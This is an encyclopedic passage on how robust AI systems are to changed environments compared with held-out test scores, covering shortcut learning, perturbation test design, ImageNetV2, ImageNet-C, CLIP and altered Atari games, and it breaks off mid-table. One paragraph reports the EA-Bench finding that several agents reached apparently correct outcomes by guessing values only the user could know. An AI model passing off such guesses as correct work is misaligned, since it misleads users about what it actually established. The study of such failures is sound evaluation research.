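# Robustness of AI capabilities to changed environments, compared with held-out test performance

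## Held-out tests and perturbation tests

In machine learning, robustness is the degree to which a trained system keeps working when its environment or tasks differ from those in training. The system may be an image classifier, a game-playing program, a robot arm or an agent, which is an AI system that acts over many steps and sees the results of its actions. Developers usually measure what a system can do with a held-out test, which uses examples kept out of training but drawn from the same source as the training data. In a perturbation test, the tester takes the same kind of tasks, makes one controlled change to the environment, the input or the task setting, and measures how much of the system's success remains.

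In a held-out test, a developer splits a collection of examples at random, trains the system on one part and scores it on the other. A system that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on the second part, so a good score is evidence of learning. The test depends on the assumption that the same process produces the training and test cases and the same sampling selects them (often abbreviated "i.i.d.", for independent and identically distributed). In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the result as a contract about average performance on future data from the training distribution, which does not cover data from anywhere else.

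### Two averages

Suppose a developer trains an agent to buy the cheapest train ticket for a given journey, on a booking site that always lists fares from the lowest up. Call P the probability distribution over such tasks. Call π the agent's policy, the rule (usually a trained network) by which it chooses its next action, and let s(π, x) be 1 if the policy succeeds on task x and 0 if it fails. The held-out test estimates the clean score:

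C = E[ s(π, x) ], with x drawn from P.

Now let T be a stated family of changes, for instance all the ways of shuffling the list of fares, and let t be one change from it. The perturbation test estimates the perturbed score:

Q = E[ sₜ(π, t(x)) ], with x drawn from P and t drawn from T.

E is the average. The small t on s is there because the scoring rule may have to change with the task. Applying T to a single task produces a perturbation family, which is a set of versions of that task made by the same kind of change. In this example, the family is one journey with its fares in twenty different orders.

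In every example from P, the top fare is the cheapest, so a policy that always clicks on the top fare has a clean score of 1. If every change in T moves the cheapest fare away from the top, the policy's perturbed score is 0. A policy that reads the prices scores 1 on both. The held-out test cannot distinguish these two policies, even with more examples from P. Position in the list is a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts success in the training setting but is not what the task is about.

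A high clean score guarantees a minimum perturbed score only where the two sets of tasks overlap. If no kind of task is more than twice as common among the changed tasks as under P, and the scoring rule stays the same, then an agent that fails 5% of the time under P fails at most 10% of the time after the change. The multiplier, two in this example, grows as the overlap shrinks. Unsorted lists have probability zero under P, so no finite multiplier exists, and Q can be anywhere between 0 and 1 whatever C is.

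Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, give a real example almost as simple as the invented one. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images of the same kind, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer indicated the shape. At least three rules would classify the held-out images correctly, based on shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or location, and the network had learned the location rule. Mirroring every image left to right would swap the positions of stars and moons, so a pure location rule would get every image wrong.

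D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two situations in which training settles on such a rule. In the first, the shortcut carries information that the proper features lack. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph did not show, so the best possible held-out score required using the ink. In the second, a good rule and a bad one score equally well, nothing in the data favors either, and the one the model learns depends on chance details of training.

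D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On held-out photographs from the ImageNet collection, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about twenty times as large. The held-out scores were no use for predicting which copies would do better on the pixelated photographs.

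Other kinds of held-out evidence have the same weakness. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) uses small image classifiers to compare statistics proposed for predicting how well a network will generalise. It concludes that a statistic that tracks the held-out result need not track the result on corrupted images. A theorem in *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) offers one possible explanation. It treats a learner as a structured part, which behaves the same in the held-out and changed settings, plus a loosely constrained part that can exploit shortcuts. Held-out performance then depends mainly on how well the shortcut part fits, and performance in the changed setting depends mainly on how well the structured part fits. The theorem assumes this decomposition, and whether a given network divides up this way is an open question. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025)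 reports that for models trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), excelling on one fixed distribution can reduce robustness.

### Four tests that are easy to confuse

Four procedures pass for tests of generalisation, and only one of them estimates Q.

A fresh test set is a new held-out test that researchers collect later by the same procedure, to check whether scores on the old one were inflated. Scores become inflated when developers try many designs and keep whichever does best on the same test. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) reported a possible example in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*, using ALFRED, a benchmark of household tasks in simulated rooms. Their agent completed 13.8% of the tasks in one set of unfamiliar rooms, compared with 12.55% for a rival. In another set of unfamiliar rooms, their agent completed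 8.57% and the rival 15.43%. They suspect that they had fitted their design choices to the first set by repeatedly testing on it. This may not explain the whole result, because the two sets of rooms look different by design, and a change of random seed alone could move the success rate by about 3 points.

Game research often tests on new levels from the same generator, a program that builds each level from a random seed. In Procgen, a suite of such games, the standard procedure is to train on 200 levels and test on the generator's full range. This still estimates C, though it is a stricter test than replaying the training levels, which was long the norm in reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that a tester who can only draw seeds cannot control any single factor. To isolate one, somebody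 must label the levels or break the generator into its parts. A generator of booking tasks could produce endless new journeys and fares but still sort every list by price.

In a controlled perturbation, the tester changes a chosen factor and leaves the rest alone. This is the procedure that estimates Q, and it lets the tester attribute a fall in the score to that factor.

Average accuracy over T measures robustness to ordinary variation, but an adversary searches for the change that the agent handles worst, so the minimum over T measures robustness to attack. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) distinguishes ordinary accuracy, average accuracy over a family of corruptions weighted roughly by how often they occur in the world, and accuracy under the worst small change that someone can tailor to the classifier. The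 last two can differ widely. An agent that handles 19 of the 20 fare orders for each journey, failing on a different one each time, has an average accuracy of 95%, but an adversary who studies the agent and then chooses the order can reduce its accuracy to 0%.

Both numbers depend on what T contains, so a robustness score means very little unless the family is stated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that if the set of test environments is too large, it includes environments with arbitrary labels, where no system could succeed. If the set is too narrow, it may omit the change that matters in use. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, also ask evaluators to state how large the change is and what the training had already covered.

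### Building a perturbation family

The builder begins by choosing one factor to vary. Robot suites, for example, vary the camera viewpoint or the arm's starting position. In tests of language-model agents, *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) alters exactly one of the information sources that the agent reads, so that any difference has one candidate cause. The test also depends on how the new values relate to those used in training. Kirk and colleagues imagine a simulated body that trains with varying friction at normal gravity, and with varying gravity at normal friction. A test could stay within those ranges, combine low friction with low gravity for the first time, or go outside the ranges.

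The next step is to specify the edit precisely enough that two people would apply it the same way. "Reorder the fares at random, and leave the prices, times and station names as they are" is precise enough, but "Make the page more confusing" is too vague. Some test builders use a fixed list of edits, while others, including some who rewrite programs, define a probability distribution over variants and sample from it.

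The changed task must remain solvable; otherwise, failing it isn't evidence of a weakness in the agent. *Capture the Flags* (2026), which transforms hacking exercises, starts from exercises that current models could already solve and that come with a working solution program. It reruns the program after each transformation to confirm that the exercise is still solvable. Starting from exercises that models can solve is also useful because a task that the agent always fails can't show a drop in performance.

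The scoring rule may then need revision. If the edit deletes the travel date from the user's request, the agent can still succeed, but only by asking for it. A scoring rule that checks only the final ticket would reward a lucky guess. In *EA-Bench*, Xu, Wan and Zhao (2026) withheld information from agents doing everyday digital work and found that several models reached apparently correct outcomes by guessing values that only the user could know. In *AgentPerturb*, the correct final answer stays the same after such a deletion, and the revised rule requires the agent to ask for the missing item, which a simulated user then supplies.

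Each variant also needs its own check, because an edit that is usually harmless can break a particular task. For *AgentPerturb*, Xu and colleagues had a separate language model confirm that each variant changed a single source, kept the original goal, left at least one route to success and would run. They also used automatic checks, such as test execution, and regenerated any variant that failed. A language model can overlook a broken task. Rerunning a known solution is stronger evidence, but many office tasks have no known solution.

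Last, the builder sets the strength of the edit. Scores won't change if the edit is too weak, and the tester learns little about machines if it is so strong that people fail too. Hendrycks and Dietterich apply each of their image corruptions at five levels of severity and combine the results, so that the outcome doesn't depend on a single setting. For the booking site, strength might be how far down the list the cheapest fare is moved.

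### When the answer should stay and when it should move

Shuffling the fares is a meaning-preserving change because the same behaviour is still correct afterwards. Raising the price of the cheapest ticket until another one undercuts it is a meaning-changing change because a different behaviour is then correct. An agent that buys the 6:15 ticket before and after the shuffle has done well, but it has made a mistake if it still buys that ticket after the price has doubled. Counting how often behaviour stays the same therefore measures robustness only for meaning-preserving changes, and an agent that ignored the screen entirely would get a perfect score.

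The same edit can be of either type, depending on where it is made. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on deciding whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing. Both models had about 91% accuracy on ordinary test data. When the testers replaced a person's name with the same new name in both questions, the answer should not have changed, but BERT failed 11.8% of these cases and RoBERTa 9.4%. When they changed the name in only one question, the answer should have been "different", and the failure rates were 35.1% and 30.1%. A test suite with only the first version of the edit would have missed the larger weakness, a tendency to call questions duplicates because most of their words match.

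Training for stability can make that weakness worse. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied image classifiers trained to resist small malicious changes. They altered images slightly so that human labellers saw a different class, while the output of some of the best of these classifiers provably stayed the same. The training had taught the classifiers to ignore differences that change an image's correct class.

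### Two agents with the same clean score

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks on the booking site once each, then the same 100 tasks with the fares shuffled. Each passes 80 of the original tasks, but Agent A passes 78 of the changed versions and Agent B passes 52.

The drop is the clean score minus the perturbed score, in percentage points: 80 − 78 = 2 for Agent A and 80 − 52 = 28 for Agent B. The relative degradation is the drop divided by the clean score, which is 2/80 = 2.5% for Agent A and 28/80 = 35% for Agent B. Dividing by the clean score stops a weak system from looking robust just because it had few successes to lose. A fall from 10 to 5 is a drop of only 5 points, but it is half the successes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports the same information as perturbed accuracy divided by clean accuracy, capped at 1, which gives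 0.975 and 0.65 here. None of these figures replaces the perturbed score. An agent that passes 45 tasks on both the clean and shuffled lists has no drop but is still worse than Agent B on shuffled lists.

Real agents show the pattern too. On a benchmark of professional office work, Xu and colleagues in *AgentPerturb* recorded a clean score of 64.0 for both Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max. After perturbation the scores were 54.1 and 36.4, relative degradations of 15.5% and 43.1%. (The benchmark sample had 25 tasks, so one task is worth four points and the tie is a rough one.)

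Totals hide which tasks changed hands. An original task and its changed version form a matched pair, and each pair can come out in four ways. Suppose the invented agents produce these counts:

| | Passes both | Passes clean only | Passes changed only | Fails both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 72 | 8 | 6 | 14 |
| Agent B | 50 | 30 | 2 | 18 |

The drop is the second column minus the third, so pairs with the same result on both sides cancel out. If shuffling made no difference, each remaining pair would be equally likely to fall in either column. Agent A has 14 such pairs, split 8 to 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 79% of the time. Agent B has 32, split 30 to 2, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in four million comparisons. This calculation is called McNemar's test. Agent A's totals of 80 and 78 could also have come from any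 number of tasks from 2 to 22 passed only in the clean version, and 22 losses offset by 20 gains would need an explanation.

Agent A can lose 8 tasks even if the shuffle does nothing, because agents vary from run to run. If an agent has an 80% chance of passing any task, shuffled or not, then over 100 matched pairs it will, on average, pass 16 in the clean version only and 16 in the changed version only. The difference between its two totals has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so roughly one such comparison in six will show a drop of 6 points or more when the shuffle has no effect. The clean-only passes can also mislead a tester who reads them as damage done by the edit, since there will be many of them even when the edit is harmless.

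Variation on this scale is common even when nothing changes between runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The gap between an agent's best and worst run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the agent and its settings. The spread remained even with the model's temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness from its choice of words. One agent solved an average of 34.4% of issues in a single attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so it solved more than a third of the issues on some attempts but not others.

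The simplest safeguard is to run the clean tasks twice and fill in the same table for clean against clean, which shows how many pairs change columns without any edit. Rabanser and colleagues measure this run-to-run consistency separately. For a task with pass rate p over repeated runs, consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 when the agent always passes or always fails and 0 when it passes half the time. Looking at tasks one by one also shows when an average depends heavily on a single case. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a comparison where one configuration led by 0.054 and a single task contributed an advantage of 0.300. More runs would also help. Ten runs of each version would cut the 5.7 points to about 1.8. Agent A's 2-point drop would still be in doubt, while Agent B's 28-point drop would be far too large to attribute to chance.

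## Image classifiers on new photographs and on corrupted ones

Researchers have tested more image classifiers than any other kind of system on both new and deliberately altered examples. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2021 and uses ImageNet, whose standard held-out test has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 categories. A trained classifier normally gives the same answer each time it receives the same image, so run-to-run variation, which complicates tests of agents, hardly matters here.

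### A second ImageNet test

By 2019, developers had been tuning models against the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set to find out whether this had inflated the scores. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, collecting candidate images uploaded to the photo-sharing site Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. They then showed the images in grids of 48 to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, who selected those containing a named object. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who selected it is called its selection frequency.

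The grids also contained some of the original test images. This let the team estimate how selection frequencies were spread within each category of the old test, and they sampled ten new pictures per category to match. After removing wrongly labelled pictures by hand, they had ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 photographs. (Other researchers have since built a fresh test set for school maths problems.)

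Every model did worse on the new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. Five of the models show the pattern:

| Model | Original test (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | Drop | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet-Large | 82.9 | 72.2 | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A Large | 82.5 | 72.2 | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
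| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

Bad luck in the sampling can't account for this, since with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by only about one point. Nor does years of tuning on the old test look like the culprit. The later models came out of the most rounds of tuning, so they should have lost the most, and they lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues summarise the results with a straight line:

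new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2.

Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. The paper acknowledges that tuning could still have inflated every model's score by roughly the same amount without changing their ranking.

The remaining explanation was the photographs themselves. The team built two more test sets from the same candidates. With only pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, the average drop was 3.2 points. With the ten most often selected pictures in each category, scores rose by an average of 2.1 points. The labels in all three sets were correct, yet changing how pictures were selected moved the average score by about 14 points. That is roughly the whole range of accuracy among the convolutional networks (the dominant type of image classifier at the time) that came after AlexNet.

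Recht and colleagues also offer a simple model of why harder pictures would leave the ranking almost unchanged. Give each picture a difficulty τ and each classifier a skill s, and let the chance of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If difficulty in a test set follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a classifier's accuracy works out as

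Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) ).

Raising μ lowers every classifier's accuracy, but the more skilled classifier is still more accurate. On the probit scale, which applies the inverse of Φ to each accuracy, the old and new scores fall on a straight line. The paper presents this model as an illustration and doesn't claim it is the true explanation. The model assumes that one number captures all of a classifier's skill, so that no classifier is good with one kind of picture and bad with another.

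*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced much of the difference in difficulty between the old and new pictures to noise in matching their selection frequencies. About ten workers rated each picture, so some mediocre Flickr pictures received high marks by luck, and the matching procedure included them. The paper compares this to sorting coins. If many fair coins are flipped ten times each, any that land heads every time look like two-headed coins, but they will land heads only about half the time from then on.

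Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each picture again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old pictures and 80.7% for the new ones. After correcting for the bias, they estimated that only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. On this account, ImageNetV2 is mostly a somewhat harder test than its builders intended, and it gives little reason to think that the old scores ranked the models wrongly.

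### Corrupted copies of the old photographs

ImageNet-C keeps the original test photographs and damages them in controlled ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which all look like grain or speckles
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

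Each of the 15 types of corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 corrupted versions. The corruptions are meant to preserve meaning, since a dog in fog is still a dog. Robot researchers change cameras and lighting with the same intent. Developers are asked not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how well a classifier handles corruptions it has not seen before.

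Fog at level 3 may be much harder than a brightness change at level 3, so a plain average would mix unlike things. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network. For corruption c, with Eₛ the error rate at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (the same sum for AlexNet).

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, with values from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted glass.

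A model can improve its mCE just by classifying better in general. Suppose AlexNet's error rises from 44% on clean pictures to 80% in fog, and a newer network's error rises from 24% to 60%. The newer network's corruption error is 60/80 = 75%, an improvement over AlexNet, even though fog raised both networks' error by 36 points. A second measure, the relative mCE, compares these rises, and here it would be 36/36 = 100%. In the real results, clean error fell from 43.5% for AlexNet to 23.9% for ResNet-50, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found negligible change in relative robustness.

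### Effective robustness

Comparing drops is not quite fair either, because on ImageNetV2 better models tend to have smaller drops without any special robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, corrected for this. (A distribution shift is any difference between the source of the training data and the source of the test data. They call it natural if the test images are unedited and synthetic if someone has altered them.) They fit a curve β through the scores of ordinary models, which gives the accuracy to expect under the shift from a given held-out score. A model's effective robustness is how far it beats that expectation:

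ρ = accuracy under the shift − β(held-out accuracy).

For a worked example, take the straight line for ImageNetV2 as β. Model A scores 82% on the original test and 70.8% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 1.11 × 82 − 20.2 = 70.8, so A's effective robustness is zero. Model B scores 60% and 48.4%. The line predicts 1.11 × 60 − 20.2 = 46.4, so B's effective robustness is 2 points. B's drop is actually the larger one, 11.6 points against 11.2, and a tester who compared drops would have called A more robust. Among real models, ResNet-152 has a predicted score of 66.7% and an actual score of 67.0%, which makes it about as ordinary as a model can be. (Taori and colleagues fit their line after stretching the accuracy scale near 0% and 100%, so their own figures differ slightly.)

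B is still much worse at classifying new photographs, and a model with a high ρ can be less accurate than an ordinary one. One of the natural tests takes groups of neighbouring video frames and scores the classifier on the frame it handles worst. Models trained to resist malicious changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on this test. However, the ResNet-50 models trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on it than the ordinary ResNet-50. They beat the accuracy predicted from their held-out scores, but the prediction was low because those scores were poor. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask for a gain in accuracy under the shift.

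The main study tested 204 models under 213 conditions. The models included 78 ordinary ones, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than usual. Models that coped unusually well with artificial corruptions mostly did not do unusually well on new photographs, which suggests that robustness is not one general property. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to malicious changes.

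Part of the reason may be that nearly every model was close to the line on ImageNetV2, which leaves little variation to predict. But the results were similar for other natural shifts. Robustness to a few individual corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, correlated with robustness to some natural shifts better than the average did, though training on those corruptions gave no substantial benefit on natural shifts. The clear exception was ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where a model trained on artificially distorted images had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. Some robustness therefore carries over, depending on the shift, but a good average on ImageNet-C was weak evidence of robustness to unedited photographs from a new source.

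Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, though the gains at the time were small. On ImageNetV2, the best result reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 percentage points to 7.5. Another model, trained on 300 million images, was slightly less accurate on ImageNetV2 than expected from its accuracy on the original test set.

### Accuracy on the line

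In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) asked how common such straight lines are. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's held-out accuracy against its accuracy under a shift, on the probit scale. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation for ImageNetV2 (219 models), 98.4% for satellite images from later years, and 99.0% for foggy versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. Old methods such as nearest-neighbour matching fell on the same lines as deep networks. Longer training, or more data from the same source, moved a model along its line but not above it.

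Where such a line exists, held-out scores are a good guide to which of two models will do better after the shift. Predicting the size of the drop also requires measuring at least a few models under the shift. Held-out scores are of little use for comparing models that score nearly the same, like the 50 copies of ResNet-50 that D'Amour and colleagues trained.

Miller and colleagues also found shifts where the line fits poorly. The most striking example is Camelyon17, where a classifier must detect tumours in tissue slides from a hospital that did not contribute to the training data. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently. Among models with 95% accuracy on the held-out test, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. The line also fit poorly for one version of a wildlife-camera dataset and for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10. With Gaussian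 noise, it explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the pictures, it explained 93%.

Their theory gives a hint about when to expect a line. Picture two classes as two round clouds of points in a space with very many dimensions, and a classifier as a flat boundary between them. Let the shift move the clouds closer together or further apart, change their spread, and also push them in a random direction. In so many dimensions, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly irrelevant to any given boundary. What remains is a change that affects all the classifiers alike:

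Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ k × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy),

where k is the change in the distance between the clouds divided by the change in their spread. With k = 0.7, a classifier with 90% accuracy falls to about 82%, and one with 80% falls to about 72%.

The argument requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifiers. If an adversary studies the classifiers and then picks the direction, the line can disappear. A perturbation that a tester designs to remove a suspected shortcut, such as shuffling the fares on the invented booking site, should have a similar but smaller effect.

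*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that a higher held-out score can even go with a lower score on shifted data when models memorise wrongly labelled training examples and the data contain irrelevant features.

### What web-scale training changed

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and captions from the web. It classifies a photograph by finding the category name that fits it best, without training on ImageNet's labelled examples. On several natural shifts it did far better than ImageNet-trained models with similar accuracy on ImageNet. Either it had learned more general features from its varied data, or that data had included pictures much like the ones in the tests.

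Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues tested the second explanation on LAION, a public collection of the same kind, in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023). They found that LAION contained near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of sketches, while ImageNet's training set contained near copies of 0.04%. For each test picture, they removed every LAION picture that resembled it more closely than anything in ImageNet's training set did, and retrained CLIP from scratch.

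Removing close copies of the ImageNet-Sketch test pictures from CLIP's training data meant discarding 8.3 million pictures, and accuracy on that test fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. The trend among ImageNet-trained models would predict about 14%. The same procedure for ImageNetV2 left accuracy practically unchanged, at 59.8% compared with 59.7%. Close copies of the test pictures therefore explained only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

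The earlier clean-up deleted only the closest matches to the test images, so many other drawings, paintings and similar renditions remained in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), published a year later by most of the same group, estimated that around 11 million had survived. The team built a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, then trained one CLIP model on 57 million photographs and another on 57 million random pictures from the same collection. They also cleaned the test sets, some of which mixed the two kinds. On renditions, the photograph-only model had 17.8% accuracy and the other model had 39.6%. On photographs, the scores were 39.7% and 37.0%. When the team replaced 13 million images in the photograph-only training set with renditions, accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8%.

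So CLIP's apparent ability to generalize from photographs to drawings depended largely on having trained on drawings. Its advantage on unedited photographs from new sources does not seem to depend on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that the photograph-only model had the same effective robustness as models trained on the full mixture, on a group of tests that included ImageNetV2. These models are small by current standards, although the relative loss on renditions was stable from 4 million to 57 million training pictures.

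Developers still report results on the old tests. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) uses ImageNetV2 as one of its natural shifts. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a large vision model trained without labels, reports results on both ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-C. The model was 0.7 to 0.9 points behind two rivals on the original ImageNet test, practically level with them on ImageNetV2, and the most robust of the models compared on ImageNet-C. The narrowing of the gap on ImageNetV2 is no larger than the sampling error of a 10,000-picture test, so it is weak evidence about robustness.

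The result on ImageNet-C is also hard to interpret because models trained on web collections have already seen most of its corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out in *LAION-C* that these collections are full of blurry, grainy and heavily compressed pictures, and that scores on ImageNet-C are levelling off. They designed six stranger distortions, including rebuilding the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers, and cutting it into bent vertical lines. They reduced the task to 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, so that people could attempt it too.

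One large CLIP-based model classified 99.8% of the undamaged pictures correctly but only 45.2% of the mosaics and 24.6% of the pictures with stickers. To check that the task was still solvable, Li and colleagues trained this model on the distortions, and its scores rose to 80.6% and 67.4%. The distorted pictures therefore still contained enough information for much better results.

The team also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best human participants on most distortions, and had a large lead on stickers. People did better than every model on the most severe vertical lines. A few years earlier, people had been far ahead on tests of this kind. The models and the people often failed on different pictures, and the team thinks the models probably use cues that people don't, including the background. Backgrounds can also mislead, and *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026)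 reports that recognition declines steadily as an object and its background become less related in meaning.

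## Atari agents in simplified games

Researchers test image classifiers on new photographs, but for years they tested each game-playing agent on the same game used to train it. The standard benchmark was the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. An agent trained on a game such as Pong or Ms. Pac-Man was tested with the same mazes, colours and opponents. By 2020 agents had reached superhuman scores on all the games this way. These scores could not show which features of a game an agent relied on, because the features were the same in training and testing.

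The early version of the software was also deterministic, so the same button presses always produced the same game. An agent could find one good sequence of presses and replay it without using the screen image. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues tested a remedy called sticky actions in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). At each step, the game has a 25% chance of repeating the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. In the game Asterix, this cut the average score of the Brute, a program that exploits determinism, from 6,909 to 308. The score of DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen image, fell only from 3,501 to 3,123. Sticky actions show whether an agent depends on replaying a fixed sequence, but the agent is still playing the game it trained on.

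In *Schema Networks*, Kansky and colleagues (2017) trained an agent called A3C on standard Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, and tested it on altered versions of the game without further training. Their model, which learns cause-and-effect rules about objects and uses them to plan, beat A3C on every version, even though they counted only the best two of A3C's five training runs. But A3C had trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the number used in later studies.

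### Overwriting the console's memory

*HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of altered Atari games, also called HackAtari. The main study that uses it is *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025). By then the collection had more than 224 variations of 33 games.

The games' source code is proprietary, so the team could not edit the rules directly. Instead, they changed each game while it ran by overwriting the console's working memory. That memory holds numbers for things like the height of a paddle, the colour of a boxer or the position of a car. Once the team had found where a number was stored, a few lines of code could hold it fixed or replace it at every step.

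In Pong, for example, the computer-controlled opponent moves up when the ball is above its paddle and down when the ball is below, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. An agent could return the ball by watching the opponent. To test for this, the team found the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value showed that the ball was travelling towards the agent, they overwrote the opponent's height with its previous value, so the opponent stood still until the agent had hit the ball.

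In Freeway, the player moves a chicken across a ten-lane road and gets a point for each crossing. One HackAtari variation stops all the cars and moves some to preset positions. Other variations remove the monkeys and coconuts that endanger the player in Kangaroo, or shift the shields in Space Invaders three pixels to the right.

Blüml and colleagues designed most of these changes to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. Earlier researchers had tested agents on harder versions, where a lower score is ambiguous because a competent player might do worse too. If the new version is no harder, added difficulty can't explain the drop. Blüml and colleagues had people play the games as a control, rather than relying on their own judgement of what counts as easier.

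### Agents, players and scores

The main comparison covers six agents that learn from the screen image. DQN and three of its descendants (C51, MDQN and i-DQN) estimate how much future score each action will bring. PPO and IMPALA adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The team also tested object-centred agents, which receive the game as a set of objects, for example as a list of positions or a picture with the background removed. One of these, SCoBots, chooses its actions with decision trees.

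Most agents trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of non-stop play at the console's 60 frames per second, though some of the object-centred agents trained for only 40 million. The team then tested the agents, without further training, on 32 variants of 17 games with sticky actions.

Points in Pong and points in Kangaroo are not comparable, so the team converts them to a human-normalised score:

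(A − R) / |H − R|,

where A is the agent's score, R is the score of random button presses, and H is the score of a professional game tester. Random play gets 0 and the professional gets 1. A second formula measures the effect of the change:

performance change = [(M′ − R′) − (M − R)] / |M − R|.

M is the agent's score on the clean version of the game, M′ is its score on the perturbed version, and R and R′ are the scores from random play on those versions. The measure is relative degradation with the sign reversed, calculated after subtracting the random-play score from the agent's score on each version. In Pong, random play scores −20.6 on both versions. PPO scored 18 against the normal opponent and −15 against one that stands still, so its margin over random play fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%.

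For the human control, the team recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies, and kept 128 of the 160 who finished. Each person played one of 15 games. They practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes for a score, and then played one altered version for 15 minutes. These are some of the results, with the original game first and the altered one second:

| Game and change | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
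|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
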